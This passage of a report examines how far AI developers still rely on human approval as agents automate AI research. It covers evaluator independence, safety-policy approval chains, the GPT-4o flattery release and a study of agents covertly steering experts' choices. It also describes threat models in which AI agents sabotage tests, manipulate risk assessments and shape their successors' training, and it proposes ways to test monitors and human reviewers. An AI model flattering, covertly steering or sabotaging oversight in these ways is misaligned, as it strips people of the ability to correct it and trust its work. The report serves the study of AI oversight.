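- It accepted no payment from Anthropic, but the company supplied free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.
- One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or before it, received an offer and declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.
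- Criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.
- Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR is not paid, which helps it meet the financial condition. Operational independence is harder because METR studies frontier companies from the inside and needs their permission to do so. This gives it a reason to avoid offending them, whatever its staff intend.

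METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and disagreed with the August report about a threshold that the company was about to describe to investors. The terms of access have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but METR describes the company's right over the November assessment as a right to redact non-public information.

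The dropped check is harder to excuse, because Anthropic publishes figures on how it allocates its computing power, and an evaluator with access to the records was well placed to verify them.

### How the measures fit together

The automation index and METR's estimate can both be right only if AI also saves a lot of time on work that it doesn't lead. Suppose the index's percentages are shares of the time that research would take without AI. If the 26% that AI leads now took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would be only

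$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. Even a modest version of the labour gain that Cotra infers would require large savings on the tasks at AL3, where people still make the decisions. This is plausible, since an agent can finish in an hour an experiment that would have taken a researcher a week to set up. But Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to the limit of what the index allows. With a tenth of the work below AL3 and no faster than before, research could be at most about 10 times as fast, and only if everything else took no time.

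There is less disagreement about autonomy. The index has nothing at AL5, METR found no major contribution by AI alone to the core of training, and Anthropic's agents succeeded on a problem that people had chosen. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports that early evidence from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test, also points to "no". These findings come from different methods and include two from outside Anthropic, so they are better supported than any particular figure for acceleration.

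These findings may not hold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models' AI research abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The tests that still work best have a fixed goal and a quick score, and AI was already strongest at tasks of that kind. Progress in choosing goals would show up late, if at all, in a speed test or a coding benchmark.

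For now, faster execution has given people more choices to make. Anthropic says its employees, working with capable models, come up with far more ideas, projects and tools than the company can pursue. Agents can propose and run many experiments, but someone has to decide which ones get a large share of the computing power.

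## Policy documents and approval studies: which decisions people still authorise

Giving an experiment a large share of a company's chips is one of the decisions AI developers have automated least. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that senior staff still make the most consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. Developers' safety policies record who may approve what, but they can't show whether the approver decides or just signs what an AI system has prepared. The evidence therefore also includes experiments on how people respond to AI proposals.

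### Who approves training, internal use and release

The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, and two older documents, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Decision | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Nobody named for a single run; two officers approve the development plans that follow from a risk report | Nobody named; development must halt at the highest risk level until the company has specified safeguards | Nobody named; the company may put development on hold |
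| Use a model internally | The same two officers, partly after the fact | Company leadership, for agents that substantially advance capability | A governance body, for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research skills |
| Release a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | A governance body, if the model has reached a critical capability level |
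| Weaken safeguards | Nobody named | Company leadership decides which safeguards are sufficient | No separate approver named |

Anthropic describes the most detailed chain of approval. Every three to six months, its experts write a risk report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that a model's marginal risk is small, meaning that it adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

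Anthropic can start using a new model internally between risk reports, and part of the check comes after that use begins. If the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next risk report must then explain how the company made the decision.

Anthropic does not say who must approve weaker safeguards. It promises either to maintain the safeguards in its latest risk report or to track and report noteworthy changes. Under this wording, the company could make a monitor less sensitive and report the change months later, provided it had made a strong attempt to keep the risk from rising significantly. Its internal rules may be stricter.

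Pistillo and colleagues quote a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic considers requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. The company has not specified which decisions. The requirement would be a serious constraint if it covered every change to a monitor, but would add little to the current policy if it covered only public releases.

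At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leadership makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind assigns approval to governance bodies instead of named officers, so outsiders can't tell which individual would be accountable for a mistake.

Anthropic's approvers have more discretion than they used to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's original commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. The original commitment, like a fixed rule, would have settled part of the decision about pausing in advance,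 and removing it returned that part to executives.

Outside review partly makes up for this. Anthropic must obtain it when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic says that since April the trust has been able to request reviews and has had to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish criticism but can't stop a release.

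Approvers also depend on the evidence they receive. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and manipulate the results. It recommends very high standards of evidence in that case, but doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In an account published a week later, the company described the evidence that its staff had considered before the launch:

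- Automated evaluations looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers, who try out a model by hand, thought that its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, so staff had to decide whether a few people's negative impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. They launched it, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

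People made this decision, and no AI system had recommended it. But the automated measures covered only what someone had thought to measure, and only the testers' unease suggested that they had missed something. The approvers gave that unease less weight because the testers had not quantified it.

OpenAI now requires staff to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a release even when user trials look good. The company also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add evaluations for flattery, and let some users try new versions early and give feedback. Someone still has to decide how strong a tester's impression must be to stop a launch, which it now can.

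### The covert-preference study

The people who approved the GPT-4o update knew that the testers' assessments conflicted with the scores. When an AI agent has prepared the analysis, an approver may not see any such conflict. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. People with formal authority tend to approve the proposals of those who prepare the options.

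In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how much real authority experts keep when they work with an agent. They ran a randomised trial with 50 professionals in causal inference, the statistical work of estimating what effect something had. The trial tested what Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes as the usual assumption, that an agent does the work while the expert makes the important decisions.

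Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative. They estimated how much a subsidised advice service had raised farms' productivity, then recommended either extending it to every farm or ending it. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the cooperative's board wanted an improvement of about 3% to 4%. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

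*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a task that required four analytical choices, each between two defensible options. For example, analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. They could either compare farms after adjusting for their differences or compare how farms with and without the service had changed over time.

For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants didn't know the agent had an assigned preference.

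| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Analytical choices that matched the agent's preference | 86%, compared with 50% by chance |
| Effect of the agent's preference on the analytical choices | 72 percentage points |
| Effect of the agent's disagreement on whether people abandoned a side they had taken | 53 points |
| Effect of the agent's preference on the final recommendation | 17 points (p = 0.069) |
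| Effect on recommending a policy that contradicted the participant's own estimate | 23 points (p = 0.110) |
| Participants who repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices | 77% |
| Participants who mentioned the agent in any answer | 15% |

The 72 points are a better measure of influence than the 86%, because people would often have picked the agent's option anyway. If participants follow the agent 86% of the time whichever way it leans, they choose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent opposes it:

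$$86\% - 14\% = 72 \text{ percentage points}$$

If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip decided the outcome in about 72% of cases. In the other 28%, the participant would have made the same choice either way.

The agent had much less effect when it argued directly for a final recommendation, and in a sample this small the 17 points could be due to chance. However, the earlier choices had already shaped the estimate behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four analytical preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An executive who checks only the final recommendation may therefore be doing so after most of the decision has been made.

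Participants recalled most of their choices accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect, according to 凤凰网.

The study shows that the agent influenced participants' choices, but it doesn't show harm, because both options were reasonable each time. Using AI also seems to have improved the work. Serious errors of method or coding appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The sample was small, the task was fictional, and KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, though late registration can't easily explain an effect of 72 points. A company's executives have more time and more advisers than these analysts did, but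 they are also further from the data.

Human colleagues also influence each other, but they don't all have the same preferences. If ten teams use the same model, its default preference can lead them to the same conclusion, which can then look like ten independent confirmations. The researchers warn that this could make AI safety reviews less independent. They suggest that agents present the strongest case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own.

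Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another trial, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about money or emotional problems. Each scenario had a best option, but some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by a factor of about five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The participants were ordinary consumers, not specialists, so the trial is weaker evidence about expert approval than about how poorly people's satisfaction reveals bad advice.

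### Over-reliance on automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating a task can make it harder for people to supervise, partly because they lose practice at it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite newer experiments with a similar result. In one, software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, did not save much time.

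Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by automated advice. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced were right 80% and 20% of the time. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes another study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

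Experts can also be unaware of what influenced them. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices, which swayed both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. The analysts who worked with Claude likewise rarely mentioned it when explaining their choices.

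Accountability seems to help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. This is a reason to name the individuals who answer for an approval, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for releases, though it doesn't solve the problem of decisions that come too often for anyone to check.

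### The dispute over human approval

Pistillo and colleagues argue that handing over review and authorisation makes it more likely that people will lose control of an AI system. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers can't guarantee that an agent has the goals they intended, and their tests increasingly fail to reveal when it doesn't.
2. As developers delegate more research, an agent with unintended goals may end up working on its own successor.
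3. It could then influence the successor's training or sabotage the tests meant to expose its faults.
4. The company deploys a more capable model with the same unintended goals, and that model helps to build the next one.

They call this a misalignment cycle. People could interrupt it at the third step by noticing the sabotage, or at the fourth by refusing to deploy the model. If agents also review the work and authorise deployment, people lose both opportunities. Today's agents already work on training and evaluation, so the risk doesn't require agents that improve themselves without human help.

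Developers reply that human review is slow. Anthropic predicts that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck. If people's work takes up 10% of a project's time, automating the rest can make the project at most 10 times as fast. Reducing the human part to 5% raises the limit to 20 times, and reducing it to 1% raises it to 100 times. As automation advances, each remaining approval therefore limits speed more, and a company that keeps it may fall behind one that doesn't.

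They also have evidence that people miss a lot. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Chan and colleagues, who take neither side, list further ways automation could improve oversight. Agents leave detailed logs, they can be watched continuously, which people would not accept for themselves, and automating routine work could give researchers more time to supervise.

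The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. This suggests that detailed human review is already failing and is therefore a weak safeguard, but also that people may soon be unable to judge the larger decisions they still make.

A reviewer that misses most faults can still be useful if it catches some that other reviewers miss. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of serious faults and a person would catch a fifth of those. Adding the person lowers the share missed to 8%. Adding a second AI monitor that misses all the same faults as the first leaves the share at 10%, however accurate the second monitor is. Nobody has published good measurements of how much the errors of monitors and human reviewers overlap in frontier research.

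The argument that human approval is a bottleneck is strongest for small, frequent decisions. No company could have people approve a billion agent actions a month. Releases and major training runs are rare enough that a week of human deliberation adds relatively little delay, and mistakes in them have serious consequences. Changes to monitoring fall in between, because engineers may make them often but a single bad one can hide many later failures.

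Several proposals divide the work between AI and people. Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for problems, including misconduct by employees, while its officers still make the final decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a disclosure standard, and want companies to state which decisions they will never delegate. They don't ask companies to stop automating. Bodkin and colleagues would let AI do most of the work as long as the responsible people can explain that work.

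### Proposed tests of human oversight

Apollo Research has tested the classifiers that approve agents' actions at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures into records of real sessions. No company has published a comparable test of the people who review what such systems flag. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American clinical laboratories already have to test samples whose results only the examiners know.

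If monitors flag 90% of planted flaws and people recognise 80% of those, the whole system catches 72%. It would catch far fewer if people read only a tiny fraction of the flags, as they do at Anthropic. A test with planted flaws would probably still overstate performance, because reviewers who suspect a test are more careful.

Companies could test approvers the same way, with deliberately flawed proposals for a training run or a release. But such decisions are rare. If executives rejected eight of ten planted proposals, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Ten false release proposals would also take up a lot of senior staff's time. The test is more practical for frequent decisions, such as changes to a monitor.

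A second measure is the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. A sudden increase would show that reviewers can't keep up. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to count separately the flags that agents resolve without a person, since otherwise a company could shorten its average times by removing people from the process.

They would also have companies publish a list of decisions reserved for people and report every case in which an agent made one. The list might include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model internally, relaxing the monitoring of agents and shutting a model down. Companies would also disclose how much computing power agents can use on experiments without asking. A list is easy to check for omissions, but it doesn't show how carefully people make the decisions on it.

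Chan and colleagues propose a short survey whenever someone signs off a major decision. It would ask whether AI generated the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and what oversight people had over it. They think staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The covert-preference study suggests that staff would also understate it unintentionally, so companies should compare the answers with the agents' logs.

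Another proposal is to trace defects in random samples of AI-written code, analyses and reports on training runs. For each output, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had and when they were found. If reviewed work had as many late-discovered defects as unreviewed work of similar difficulty, the review would add little. The comparison has to allow for difficulty because people probably review the riskiest work most.

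Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, test what people understand instead of what they catch:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and study it.
2. They question the people responsible, who may not use AI during the meeting. Between them, these people have to explain all the key aspects.
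3. The auditors grade the answers. They expect deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the findings. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field often can't.
4. If the team fails, it has to stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it has remedied the problem. It can appeal.
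5. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release and has to withdraw affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on such proof. Auditing only a sample would keep the effort modest, and researchers might study agents' work more carefully if they knew they could be audited. Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. This could mean that review has weakened or that the code needed fewer comments.

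A team could pass such an audit and still have deferred to an agent. The analysts in Anthropic's study remembered most of their choices and could give reasons for them, but many of the reasons came from Claude. Auditors could check for deference by asking which alternatives the team had rejected and what would have changed its mind. A record of people's own views, made before the agent gives its recommendation, would be better evidence of independence.

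### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover internal governance, the danger that a model will evade oversight during internal use, and how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Companies send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

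New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the European Union, companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to giving the AI Office a safety framework and model reports. They have to assign responsibility within the company for managing systemic risks and justify their decisions to proceed. The EU's AI Act also requires that people who oversee high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, can understand those systems' limits. That provision covers the use of such products, not the research that produces a frontier model.

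GovAI notes that all three sets of rules built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. This helps explain why the rules require a process but let each company design it. A company can comply by describing an approval committee without disclosing how often the committee rejects a proposal or how much of the supporting analysis AI wrote. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that current and proposed laws mostly do not require companies to provide specific information about how much research and decision-making they have delegated.

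In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended making companies report how far they have automated AI research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the reporting would resemble the automation levels that Anthropic publishes voluntarily. They want figures for each kind of task, and a warning when AI leads every task in a line of research. Automation levels would not show who approved a training run or relaxed a monitor, so regulators would also need the list of decisions reserved for people and the results of tests on the people who make them.
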